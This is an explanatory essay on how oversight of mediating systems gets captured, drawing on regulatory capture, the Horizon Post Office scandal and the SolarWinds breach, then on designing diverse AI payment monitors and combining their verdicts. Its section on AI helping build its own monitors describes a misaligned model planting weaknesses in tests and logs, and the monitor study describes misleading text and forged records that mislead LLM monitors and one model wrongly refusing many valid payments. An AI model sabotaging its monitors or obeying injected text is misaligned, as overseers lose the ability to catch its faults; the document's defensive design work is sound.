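Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves that industry. One of his examples was the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railroads. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where trucks competed less with trains because rail journeys were long. Texas and Louisiana allowed 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railroad station, but only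 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the railroad. This lower limit protected the railroads, though officials could defend a weight limit as a way to protect the roads.

Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now associate it with the idea. ProMarket (2021) attributes the industry's advantage partly to information, since producers are well informed and organized while consumers are not. Another ProMarket essay objects that Stigler's phrase "as a rule" is too strong.

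Later work gave information a larger role. In Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), a legislature relies on an agency to learn about a firm's costs, and the firm can gain by persuading the agency to withhold what it finds. Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes how companies can also gain influence by sending an agency more material than its staff can process.

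Like the agency in Laffont and Tirole's model, a mediating system sits between the facts and the people who decide. Anyone who controls what the system passes on can influence the decision without persuading or bribing the decision-makers. Stigler's account of votes and lobbying applies less well, because a company's overseers can dismiss a manager or a supplier much faster than voters can change a law, but only if they learn that something is wrong.

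### Five parties who could gain control

| Party | What it could change | What overseers would notice | Main safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | The system's software, settings or inputs | Perhaps nothing until someone finds the intrusion | Monitors and records on separate systems | Access documented, altered verdicts inferred |
| Insider who sets thresholds and instructions | Which cases count as low risk | A slightly shorter queue | Approval of every change by a second person | Inferred |
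| Vendor | The model, and access to its records | Different verdicts, or nothing | The customer's own tests and copies of records | Documented for accounting software |
| Managers being overseen | What the system reports, and to whom | Favorable summaries, few warnings | A reporting line to people outside their control | Documented for accounting software |
| AI whose work is reviewed | Its account of its work, and any monitors it helps build | Passed tests and clean logs | Monitors and logs that it cannot edit | Leniency measured, sabotage inferred |

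The insider may need to make only a small change. Suppose an employee of the payments company sets the model to clear everything from one supplier, and an accomplice sends a false $10,000 invoice in that supplier's name every week. The company loses $520,000 a year. The model used to miss 10 of 100 bad payments in a five-day week and now misses 11 of 101, so its miss rate rises only from 10 to 10.9 percent. A test on past bad payments would show no change unless some of them involved that supplier.

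Random checks would probably uncover the fraud, but slowly. If reviewers check 300 of the 10,000 payments each day, they have a 3 percent chance of drawing the false invoice in a given week and a 79 percent chance of drawing at least one in a year. If the same employee also chooses the sample, the reviewers may never draw one. A colleague who has to approve every change to the settings could stop the fraud before the first invoice arrives.

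### Horizon and the sub-postmasters

The British Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 2000. Fujitsu, a technology company, ran it for most of its life. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. If the branch held less, the sub-postmaster who ran it had to pay the difference. According to the Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), sub-postmasters could not dispute a figure within the system. They had to call a helpline, and the Post Office treated even contested shortfalls as debts.

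It also prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. More than 1,000 people faced prosecution over that period, and more than 10,000 are now seeking redress, according to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*.

Fujitsu controlled most of the evidence that could have cleared the sub-postmasters. It held a record of every keystroke in a branch and kept logs of known errors. It could also insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without telling the sub-postmaster, and an inserted transaction would look like the sub-postmaster's own work. In one sub-postmistress's case, the High Court judge found that the supposed investigation consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit", according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation*.

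Fujitsu maintained Horizon, kept its records and also supplied a prosecution witness, an employee who gave statements that the system was reliable. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that this employee had known of at least two bugs and left them out of the statements.

The Post Office had a contractual right to the information, so Fujitsu's control does not fully explain the failure to disclose it. In one case, the Post Office resisted a defendant's request for Horizon data because the contract limited how many requests the Post Office could make each year. The Court of Appeal knew of no case among the 42 before it in which the Post Office had disclosed the error logs to the defendant.

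Some Post Office managers had reasons not to investigate Horizon. In 2010, staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu considered a note about a bug that affected about 40 branches. The note warned that one way of correcting the accounts could reveal to branches that Horizon can lose data. A senior manager's report that year discussed an independent review and warned that any sign of doubt about Horizon would halt all prosecutions and raise questions about past ones. The report also cited past successful prosecutions as evidence that the sub-postmasters were guilty. But those prosecutions had relied on Horizon, so they could not show that it was accurate.

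In 2019 the High Court found 25 bugs in Horizon that could have affected branch accounts, with evidence that 22 of them had a lasting effect. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions. In those 39 cases, according to the court's summary, *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the prosecution had depended on Horizon and had no independent evidence that money was missing. The judges upheld the other three convictions because the reliability of Horizon's data had not been essential to the prosecution.

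Horizon was ordinary software, and nothing in the judgment suggests that anyone created its bugs deliberately. But the affair shows how a supplier and the managers who rely on it can control the evidence in a dispute. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has so far published only the first volume of its final report, which covers the human impact and compensation.

English criminal courts still presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In a March 2026 debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people could contest such evidence without proper access to the system that produced it (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*). A supplier that the payments company's model flags for fraud would have the same difficulty contesting the finding.

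### The monitoring product that let intruders in

Orion, made by the Texas company SolarWinds, monitors computer networks and manages the devices on them. Russia's foreign intelligence service breached SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The intruders hid a backdoor, a program that can give remote access, in a genuine version of Orion.

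SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the compromised update. The intruders then focused on a smaller group of valuable targets. They compromised nine federal agencies, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*. The first public clue came from FireEye, a private security company. The GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* describes how FireEye detected an intruder in its own systems in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds about the problem with Orion.

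In *Mitigate SolarWinds Orion Code Compromise*, issued on December 13, 2020, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected versions of Orion immediately and to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised. The wide reach that made Orion useful for monitoring also increased the possible damage. Three weeks later, CISA replaced the second instruction with guidance that depended on what investigators had found in each network.

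At first, the only known remedy was to disconnect Orion, so agencies lost a tool for monitoring their networks while those networks were under attack. CISA later advised agencies considering whether to use Orion to weigh the risk against the visibility it gave them. Investigators also needed records from other sources. CISA asked agencies to search their stored network traffic, but the GAO found that some had preserved less data than others, which limited the evidence.

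The intruders' main purpose was espionage, and none of these accounts describes them falsifying what Orion displayed. CISA also found that they entered some networks without using Orion. The case therefore shows that a monitoring product can give an intruder access to many organizations at once. The idea that an intruder could use a mediating AI model to hide alerts or approve payments is an inference, but a reasonable one, because such a model often has broad access to records and some power over decisions.

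Recovery could also be slow. If the payments company discovered that an intruder had controlled its model for 30 days, it would have 300,000 payments to recheck. At two minutes each, this would take 42 clerks 30 working days, and they would also have to check new payments without the model.

### When AI helps build its own monitors

An AI model can weaken oversight of its own work without planning to. The self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured is one example. A more serious problem could arise if a model also helps write the monitors, tests and logs that people later use to oversee it.

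*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the stealth and awareness of its situation needed to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, with little input from DeepMind.

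The reviewers modeled the whole system as 11 parts, including the people who assign and review work, the permission controls, the monitors and the logs. DeepMind's tests covered only one part, the language model. The reviewers then looked for ways the other parts could fail.

DeepMind uses AI to build, evaluate and interpret the safety systems that are supposed to constrain AI, a problem called "circularity". If a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, worked on a monitor or a safety test, it could leave a small weakness there. The weakness would do no harm at first, but months later a more capable model might pass the weakened test or act in a way the monitor does not cover. People would believe they had an independent safeguard, although its quality depended on the kind of system it was guarding against.

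Logs have the same problem, because a log cannot record that an event is missing from it. If the payments company's model wrote the software that records alerts, and that software skipped some, the remaining records could still look orderly.

Barrett and colleagues rate this risk as low to moderate but rising. They infer it from how developers use AI. They report no incident in which it happened, and they do not claim that anyone has sabotaged DeepMind's monitors. They worked from public documents, so they were unsure whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release.

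The reviewers consider gradual over-reliance highly plausible where oversight is weak, and it does not require a misaligned model. A team that sees good work from an AI model gives it harder tasks and checks its work less, until nobody understands the system well enough to notice a fault. This is an inference, although the reviewers point to similar drift in other safety-critical industries. An ordinary mistake can also do severe harm. In 2012, the trading company Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost it over $460 million.

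### Separation of duties

Accountants have long used separation of duties, dividing a task so that nobody can both carry out a transaction and approve or conceal it. For example, the person who orders goods does not also pay for them. The payments company could apply this to its mediating system by giving different people the power to change the model's settings, to choose payments for random checks, and to keep the records. The payment agent would have none of these powers.

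Barrett and colleagues distinguish three human roles: setting the AI's task, reviewing its output, and stopping it. If one manager has all three, a review that goes badly for the manager's project can stop with that manager and never reach anyone else. The Post Office investigated the losses it claimed to have suffered and prosecuted the suspects itself. It stopped bringing its own prosecutions in about 2015, and the Crown Prosecution Service took over.

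Giving AI agents separate permissions does not guarantee that they make decisions independently, because one agent can ask another to act for it, as happened at Anthropic. Two employees can similarly lack independence if both depend on the same manager for promotion.

The arrangement also delays urgent changes, which have to wait for a second person. A small company may not have enough suitable staff, but it could have its outside accountant choose the sample and read the list of changed settings.

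### Logs the system cannot alter

A log protects overseers only if the system and the people who run it cannot quietly rewrite it. One common technique is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short code, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. Each record rᵢ gets a code that also depends on the code before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

If someone alters the 500th payment record of the day, its code changes, and so does every code after it. If the company sends the day's last code to an outside auditor every evening, the auditor can later recalculate the chain from the stored records. A different result shows that someone has changed, removed or added a record.

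The chain can't show whether a record was true or complete when it was first stored. The log should therefore receive invoices and payment orders directly, before the mediating model reads them. It should also keep the model's version, instructions and verdict for each case. To find gaps, the company can compare the log with another organization's records. For example, if the bank has sent 10,000 payments and the log contains 9,999, someone has to find the missing one.

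Overseers also need to read the log. Horizon's keystroke records existed throughout the affair, but they were of little use to sub-postmasters who had to obtain them through the organization prosecuting them. The payments company's auditor should have a separate copy and not need the vendor's or a manager's permission to open it.

### A reporting line around the system

People who suspect that the mediating system is wrong need a way to tell overseers without going through it. In 2009 two members of parliament passed their constituents' complaints about Horizon to a government minister. The minister forwarded the letters to the managing director of the Post Office, the organization the complaints were about.

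A bypass has to lead to someone who neither runs the system nor benefits from its good reputation. At the payments company, this could be an internal auditor who reports to the board. Every refusal notice would list the auditor's phone number, which both suppliers and clerks could call. If 1 percent of the 10,000 daily payments led to a complaint and each complaint took ten minutes to read, reading them would take about 17 hours a day, or a little over two people's time. That workload would give the company a reason to have the AI model sort the complaints too, which would put the model back between the complaints and the auditor.

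The auditor also has to keep a record of the complaints. In 2013 Clarke advised the Post Office to collect all reports of Horizon problems in one place, and it began a weekly conference call. He soon heard that someone had ordered the minutes of one call to be destroyed. Clarke warned that a decision not to keep such records could amount to a conspiracy to pervert the course of justice.

### Human gatekeepers and machine records

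Human overseers can be captured too, as Stigler's regulators were, and Post Office managers chose to defend Horizon. A clerk who sorts alerts by hand can take a bribe or protect a friend, and may leave no record of why they made a decision. Replacing such gatekeepers with a model could make oversight more honest.

A model is also easier than a clerk to test for favoritism. An auditor can take 200 past invoices from a supplier, change only the supplier's name and account details, and run them through the model again. If the model clears 190 of the originals but only 120 of the altered copies, the auditor has good reason to examine its instructions. The supplier may have earned some of that preference with a long record of honest invoices, but the company can check that record. The test would work less well on a clerk, who would soon notice the repeated invoices. The Horizon affair also supports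 the case for machine records. The High Court judge called the keystroke data the best available evidence of what had happened in a branch, and the error logs contradicted the claim that the system was sound.

However, replacing 42 clerks with one model means that a fraudster who controls the model can influence all the payments, rather than the roughly 2.4 percent they could influence by bribing one clerk. The auditor's test also works only with the model version and instructions used for the original decision. If the vendor has retired that version, the auditor may be unable to repeat the decision, so the company needs to run such tests regularly while each version is still available.

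## What must differ between monitors, and how to combine their verdicts

A company can divide duties among honest people and still use monitors that all make the same mistake. It has to find monitors that fail for different reasons and decide which of them must approve a payment before it is sent. Monitors can differ in at least five ways.

| What differs | Example at the payments company | Shared failure it guards against |
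|---|---|---|
| Model family | A second model from another developer | Gaps left by shared training |
| Source of evidence | One monitor reads the invoice, another the supplier register | A forged or mistaken record |
| Method | A fixed rule compares account numbers | Text that misleads language models |
| Operator | The company runs one monitor on its own computers | A vendor's outage, faulty update or break-in |
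| Incentive | An auditor who reports to the board checks a sample | Pressure to let payments through |

Making monitors differ in one respect does little to prevent failures they share in another. A forged invoice can mislead two different models, and two monitors that use the same model can share a blind spot even when they read different records. Giving the monitors different sources of evidence is probably the most direct way to get the kind of pair that Littlewood and Miller described, in which each monitor does well where the other does badly.

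### What nuclear regulators require

Engineers faced this problem when nuclear plants began using software in reactor shutdown systems. They could usually assume that redundant copies of the older analog equipment would fail together only through slow processes such as corrosion. But copies of a program all contain the same bugs from the first day.

In 1993 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved a requirement for new plant designs. For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, the applicant must work out what would happen if a common-cause failure occurred at the same time. If that failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a different way to perform that function, with documented reasons why the same cause is unlikely to disable both. The control room must also have displays and manual controls that do not depend on the safety computer.

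*Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) describes an analysis in which engineers divide the system into blocks and assume that a block has failed. They don't specify how it failed, because they could not list every possible software error. The payments company could likewise assume that its mediating model is wrong about a payment and check what else would stop it. It would find that no other safeguard would stop the forged invoice.

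Preckshot sorts diversity into six attributes and, within each, ranks the possible differences by their effect.

| Attribute | Most effective difference | Least effective difference |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analog and digital | Different arrangement of components |
| Equipment | Different manufacturers with fundamentally different designs | Different versions of one design |
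| Function | Different physical mechanisms, such as inserting control rods and adding boron | Different response times |
| People | Different companies | Different testers or installers |
| Signals | Different quantities, sensed by different physical effects | The same quantity, sensed by a second set of similar sensors |
| Software | Different algorithms and program structure | Different programming languages |

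By this ranking, a newer version of the same AI model is a weak second check, and a fixed rule is a strong one. Signals correspond to a monitor's sources of evidence. Preckshot recommends different signals because sensors sometimes give misleading readings in unforeseen accidents, and a second set of similar sensors may be wrong in the same way.

Preckshot also warns against counting nominal differences as diversity. Two suppliers may sell the same circuit board under different labels, just as two AI compliance products could run on the same model. Preckshot treats diverse components that depend on each other as failing together. A company with little experience of reactor protection may add diversity but also make basic errors that a more experienced one would avoid.

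None of the six attributes covers incentives. The guidance deals with mistakes and malfunctions, but not with a manager who would prefer that the alarm not go off.

Plant owners found this method hard to apply because it did not specify how much diversity was enough. The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010) tries to answer that question by drawing on practice at nine nuclear plants abroad and in four other industries. It sets out three acceptable strategies: pairing digital with analog equipment, as at Sizewell in Britain; pairing two kinds of digital technology, as at Olkiluoto in Finland; or pairing two different processors of the same general kind.

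The more alike the technologies are, the more differences designers must add on purpose. The standard strategies have seven deliberate differences for an analog system paired with a digital one, nine for two digital technologies, and 12 for two processors. All three include different design companies, functions and measured quantities. A company whose monitors are all language models is closest to the two-processor case, so it needs the most other differences.

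The NRC concedes that nobody can calculate how much any of these differences reduces joint failures, so it relies on qualitative evidence and expert judgment. Its reviewers still look for diversity as a defense against hidden design defects under *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024). The payments company can count its monitors' joint failures, but reactor protection systems fail too rarely for anyone to do the same.

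### Dissimilar computers in airliners

An airliner's flight control system must fail less than once in a billion hours. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes a system that must never send wrong signals and must also stay available. The payments company has similar requirements, since it must not pay fraudsters and must keep paying its suppliers.

The NRC's 2010 study describes how Airbus and Boeing met these requirements. The Airbus A320 of 1988 has two sets of flight computers from different suppliers, with different processors. Each computer has a control channel, which steers, and a monitor channel, which makes similar calculations as a check. Separate teams programmed the two channels in different languages. If the monitor channel detects a failure, another computer takes over. The secondary set also follows simpler control rules, so an error in the primary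 set's rules won't necessarily affect it.

Boeing chose a different design for the 777 of 1995, which has three identical flight computers, each containing three different processors. Boeing considered having separate teams write the software but instead had one team write a single program, which three different compilers translated for the three processors.

Boeing gave three reasons for using a single program rather than several written by separate teams. Managing several teams would be burdensome and would itself cause errors. Keeping the teams apart would limit their contact with the system engineers, so mistakes in the requirements might go uncorrected. Separately written programs would share errors anyway, as Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests. Boeing put effort into mathematical checks of the single program instead.

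Boeing's second reason applies to AI monitors too. If the payments company separates the staff responsible for two monitors, one group may not hear about a new kind of fraud that the other has discovered. The company can avoid this by letting the staff share information about fraud while giving the monitors different records and no access to each other's verdicts.

The industry standard for aircraft systems encourages "dissimilarity", but gives designers credit only for the kinds of error that a difference can be shown to protect against. For example, Boeing's use of different processors protects against a faulty chip but not against a faulty flight rule.

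The International Space Station shows that a difference in function can help even when the hardware is the same. In April 2001, a few days after a software update, all three of its main control computers failed. The computers one level down used the same type of processor but ran different programs for different jobs. They kept life support and other basic functions going, switched to a reduced mode, and sent the main computers a restart command. One of the main computers then came back.

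### Lists of monitors that may fail together

A company with several monitors needs a rule for turning their verdicts into a decision. The drawback of simply counting approvals is that five from copies of one model get the same weight as five from unrelated monitors.

Computer scientists met the same difficulty in the 1990s with data copied across many machines. They began listing the groups of machines that may fail together, instead of specifying only how many may fail. Such a list is called a fail-prone system. *Surviving Internet Catastrophes* (2005) uses the opposite kind of list, which contains the smallest groups of computers in which at least one will survive. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) applies these lists to AI monitors that approve payments.

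Suppose the payments company has nine monitors, one for each pairing of three model families (A, B and C) with three sources (the invoice, the supplier register and the supplier's website). The company expects at most one family and one source to fail on any one payment. Suppose that on one payment, family A has a blind spot and someone has tampered with the invoice.

| | Invoice | Supplier register | Supplier's website |
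|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Family B | wrong | right | right |
| Family C | wrong | right | right |

Suppose nine monitors vote on whether a company should pay a supplier, and five of them are wrong. If the payment is a fraud, those five approve it, and a majority vote sends the money. Requiring six approvals would stop the fraud, but if the payment is good and the same five monitors wrongly block it, only four approve, and the supplier goes unpaid. No threshold works in both cases, because stopping the fraud takes at least six and paying the supplier takes at most four.

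Giving some monitors more weight does not help. There are nine ways for one family and one source to fail together, and each monitor is wrong in five of them. So whatever the weights, the wrong monitors hold at least five-ninths of the total weight in at least one of the nine cases. If those monitors approve a fraud, the approval threshold must be above five-ninths to stop it. If they block a good payment, the threshold must be four-ninths or lower to let it through, and no threshold meets both conditions.

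The company can instead check whether the approvers could all have failed together. All five monitors that approve the fraud belong to family A or read the invoice, so a failure of that family and that source could explain every approval, and the company refuses to pay. The four that approve the good payment come from families B and C and read the register and the website. A failure of one family and one source could not affect all four, so at least one of them must be right, and the company pays.

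Under this rule, three approvals from three families and three sources are enough, but five that fit the pattern in the table are not.

The rule works only if the monitors are varied enough. Suppose the company had only families A and B. If A fails on a fraud, A's monitors approve and B's block. If B fails on a good payment, the votes are the same, so no rule can tell the two payments apart. In general, a rule can handle both kinds of error only if no two groups on the list together include every monitor.

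With four families and four sources, counting approvals works again. At most seven of the 16 monitors fail, so a fraud gets at most seven approvals, a good payment gets at least nine, and the company can require eight. But that takes 16 checks on every payment. The rule can also approve a fraud if the company doesn't know everything its monitors share, for example if families A and B turn out to have the same blind spot.

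### A test with 12 monitors

Zanolini tested whether real models fail in such patterns. The test used four small models, from Meta, Mistral AI, Alibaba and Google, and three records of each payment: an invoice email, an entry in the company's accounting system and the supplier's web portal. Pairing each model with each record made 12 monitors. All 12 also saw a note in which the agent proposing the payment gave its reasons. The attacks forged a record, or placed misleading text in a record or in the note.

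Zanolini pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and pass marks before collecting the data. A pilot with 2,200 cases used a single list of joint failures, as in the grid, and failed. Two of the groups that failed together included all 12 monitors between them, so according to the theory no rule for combining their verdicts could work.

The pilot's data suggested a solution, because the two kinds of error had different patterns. Monitors that wrongly approved a fraud had all read the same forged or misleading record. Monitors that wrongly blocked a good payment came in groups of eight to ten and had read different records, because misleading text in the shared note reached every monitor. The company can therefore keep two lists of groups, one for wrong approvals and one for wrong refusals. A working rule exists if every pairing of a group from one list with a group from the other leaves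 out at least one monitor. Keeping the lists separate makes this condition easier to satisfy.

If wrong approvals stay within one source, the rule is simply to pay only if the approvers have read at least two sources. Zanolini tested this rule on 6,560 new cases, using half of the attacks to choose settings for the competing rules and the other half to compare results.

| Rule | Correct payments blocked | Frauds approved |
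|---|---|---|
| Approvals from two sources | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Best weighted vote | 7.4% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 12 approvals | 33.2% | 0.1% |
| 7 of 12 approvals (majority) | 57.1% | 0% |
| All 12 approvals | 99.3% | 0% |

Nearly all the correct payments in this test were under attack, so a company would see different rates on an ordinary day. The advantage over the weighted vote fell from 6.5 percentage points to between 3.6 and 5.3 when Zanolini tested the rules on attacks aimed at a model family that had not been used in the tuning. In three of four comparisons, it was below the five points that Zanolini had set in advance as the threshold for a useful gain.

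Sharing a source predicted well which monitors failed together (rank correlation 0.70), while sharing a model family barely predicted it (0.01). This is partly a result of the design, since a forged record can mislead only the monitors that read it. Misleading text in the shared note almost never led a monitor to approve a fraud, though that may depend on careful instructions. Under an earlier version of the instructions, which Zanolini rewrote before running any attacks, one monitor approved six of 20 frauds that involved no misleading text.

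The worst-case test failed because no rule for combining the 12 monitors' verdicts is safe against every attack in the study and also approves every good payment. One misleading note led ten of the monitors to block good payments, and the two that still approved had both read the invoice. A forged invoice could make the same two approve a fraud, so a company would see the same two approvals and ten refusals in both cases. The paper reports this as a negative result, as Zanolini's plan had specified.

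Adding a thirteenth monitor, a fixed program that compared the payment's details with the accounting record and ignored the text, restored the condition. Under the same attack, the program approved the correct payments, so the approvers had read two sources. With the program included, the two-source rule blocked 0.6 percent of correct payments, compared with 5.8 percent for the best vote. Zanolini had also planned this test in advance.

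Tests with larger models were not pre-registered. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon ignored the misleading text in all but one case, and a forged record caused errors only in the monitors that read it. For monitors built on Opus and Astra, neither the two-source rule nor an ordinary two-of-three vote made any errors, so the results give no reason to prefer either rule. DeepSeek-V3.2 blocked 45 percent of the correct payments that misleading notes targeted. When it was the only model reading all three sources, no rule for combining verdicts could correct these errors.

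Opus refused 30 percent of correct payments when the invoice email contained a line that looked like a trace of tampering, while Astra, Argon and DeepSeek refused none. A company that required every monitor's approval would have delayed those payments. Under the two-source rule, monitors that read the other two records could still approve the payments.

The payments and suppliers were invented, and Zanolini designed the three records to be independent. A real company's records may not be independent, and those that draw on the same upstream feed count as a single source. For example, if a clerk updates the supplier register from the forged email, the invoice and the register will match, and the two-source rule will allow the payment.

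An improper request can also pass every check for consistency. If an intruder takes over a manager's account and orders goods that nobody needs from a registered supplier, the invoice, register and website will all match. A duplicate bill, one of the payments company's most common problems, will also match the register and website. Catching these cases requires checking other records, such as purchase orders and payment history, and having a second person authorize large requests.

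### A requirement an organization could test

Most rules on AI oversight ask for "appropriate" or "effective" checks, which an auditor can hardly fail. A requirement for the payments company could be more definite:

1. No payment leaves until monitors that read at least two independent records have approved it. Two records count as one if the same person, supplier or data feed can change both.
2. At least one check is not a language model. A fixed rule compares the account number with the supplier register, and no model can overrule it. If the numbers differ, the payment waits until an employee has phoned the supplier.
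3. Every quarter, an auditor plants 200 bad payments among the real ones. The company fails if five or more get past all the monitors that had to approve them.
4. Twice a year, the company switches off the mediating model for half a day without warning the staff. It fails if any payment leaves that its written fallback rules would have held, or if an urgent payment misses its deadline.

The second item is stricter than Zanolini's rule, under which two other sources could outvote the register. Outdated register entries will therefore delay some legitimate payments, but a phone call is a small burden compared with a lost payment. The employee must take the number from the company's own records, because the one on the invoice may belong to the fraudster.

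The pass mark in the third item separates independent monitors from linked ones fairly well. Suppose two monitors must both approve a payment, and each misses 10 percent of bad payments. They pass the test about 95 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but only about 5 percent of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.39. With 50 planted payments and the same proportional limit, many more of the results would be due to chance.

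With planted payments, the company does not have to wait for real misses to come to light. The auditor has to stop these payments just before they reach the bank, and vary them so that the staff and the vendor don't learn to recognize them. The set should include cases like the forged invoice, because almost any pair of monitors would pass a test made up only of crude forgeries. The company still has to sample the payments its model discards, because the auditor can plant only the kinds of fraud that somebody has thought of.

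Separation of duties applies here as it does to random checks, so nobody who can change the model's settings should know which payments the auditor has planted.

### What the extra monitors cost

Model calls are a small part of the cost of using several monitors. At the prices in Zanolini's tests, a verdict cost about 0.7 cents from Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.9 cents from GPT-6 Astra. For 10,000 payments a day, three verdicts on each would cost $200 to $280, and the full grid of nine $590 to $830. Real invoices are often longer than test ones, so the actual cost may be several times higher, but it would still be small next to one $10,000 loss.

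The table assumes that each monitor reads a different source, misses 10 percent of bad payments, wrongly blocks 1 percent of good ones, and errs independently of the others. As before, a missed bad payment costs $10,000, and the delay from wrongly blocking a good one costs $15.

| Rule | Bad payments sent per day | Good payments delayed per day | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 2 | 100 | $21,500 |
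| Two monitors, both must approve | 0.2 | 199 | $5,000 |
| Three monitors, all must approve | 0.02 | 296 | $4,600 |
| Three monitors, any two must approve | 0.56 | 3 | $5,600 |

Adding a second monitor saves far more than any later choice. With three monitors and no attacks, requiring all three to approve a payment is slightly cheaper than requiring two, because delays cost so little here. But if all three must approve, an attacker who can mislead one monitor can stop the company from paying its bills. The company could require all three approvals for payments to new accounts and any two for the rest.

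A weaker monitor can be worth adding if it fails on different cases from the others. Suppose either of two strong monitors can block a payment. Each misses 5 percent of bad payments, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Together they miss 3.1 percent. If the company replaces one with a monitor that misses 15 percent but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the other's, the pair misses 1.5 percent. Li and colleagues found a similar benefit when they swapped strong but redundant judges for lower-ranked ones.

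The benefit almost disappears if the weaker monitor wrongly blocks 3 percent of good payments instead of 1 percent, because the swap then saves about $3,100 a day in fraud but adds about $3,000 a day in delay costs.

A weak monitor does the most damage when its approval helps to release a payment. Suppose any two of three monitors must approve, and one approves everything. A bad payment then needs only one approval from the other two. If each of those independently misses 10 percent of bad payments, 3.8 bad payments go out a day, nearly twice as many as with a single good monitor. The company should therefore count a monitor's approval only if that monitor catches a minimum share of the planted payments by itself.

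The added complexity is harder to estimate. Each new source needs a login, a data feed and someone to notice when the feed breaks, and it gives an intruder another way in. The program that collects the verdicts and releases the money is also a single point of failure, because a bug that made it pay regardless of the verdicts would defeat every monitor at once. Zanolini assumes this program is sound. A company can keep the program short, use fixed logic instead of a model, and have the bank independently refuse payments to accounts that are not on an approved list.

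Some payments can be checked without a language model. Zanolini accepts that if all three sources were structured records with the same fields, three fixed programs could do the whole job. Models are useful for reading an email, or for judging whether a payment makes sense at all. A small company that pays the same 50 suppliers every month might get most of the protection from a fixed rule and phone calls.
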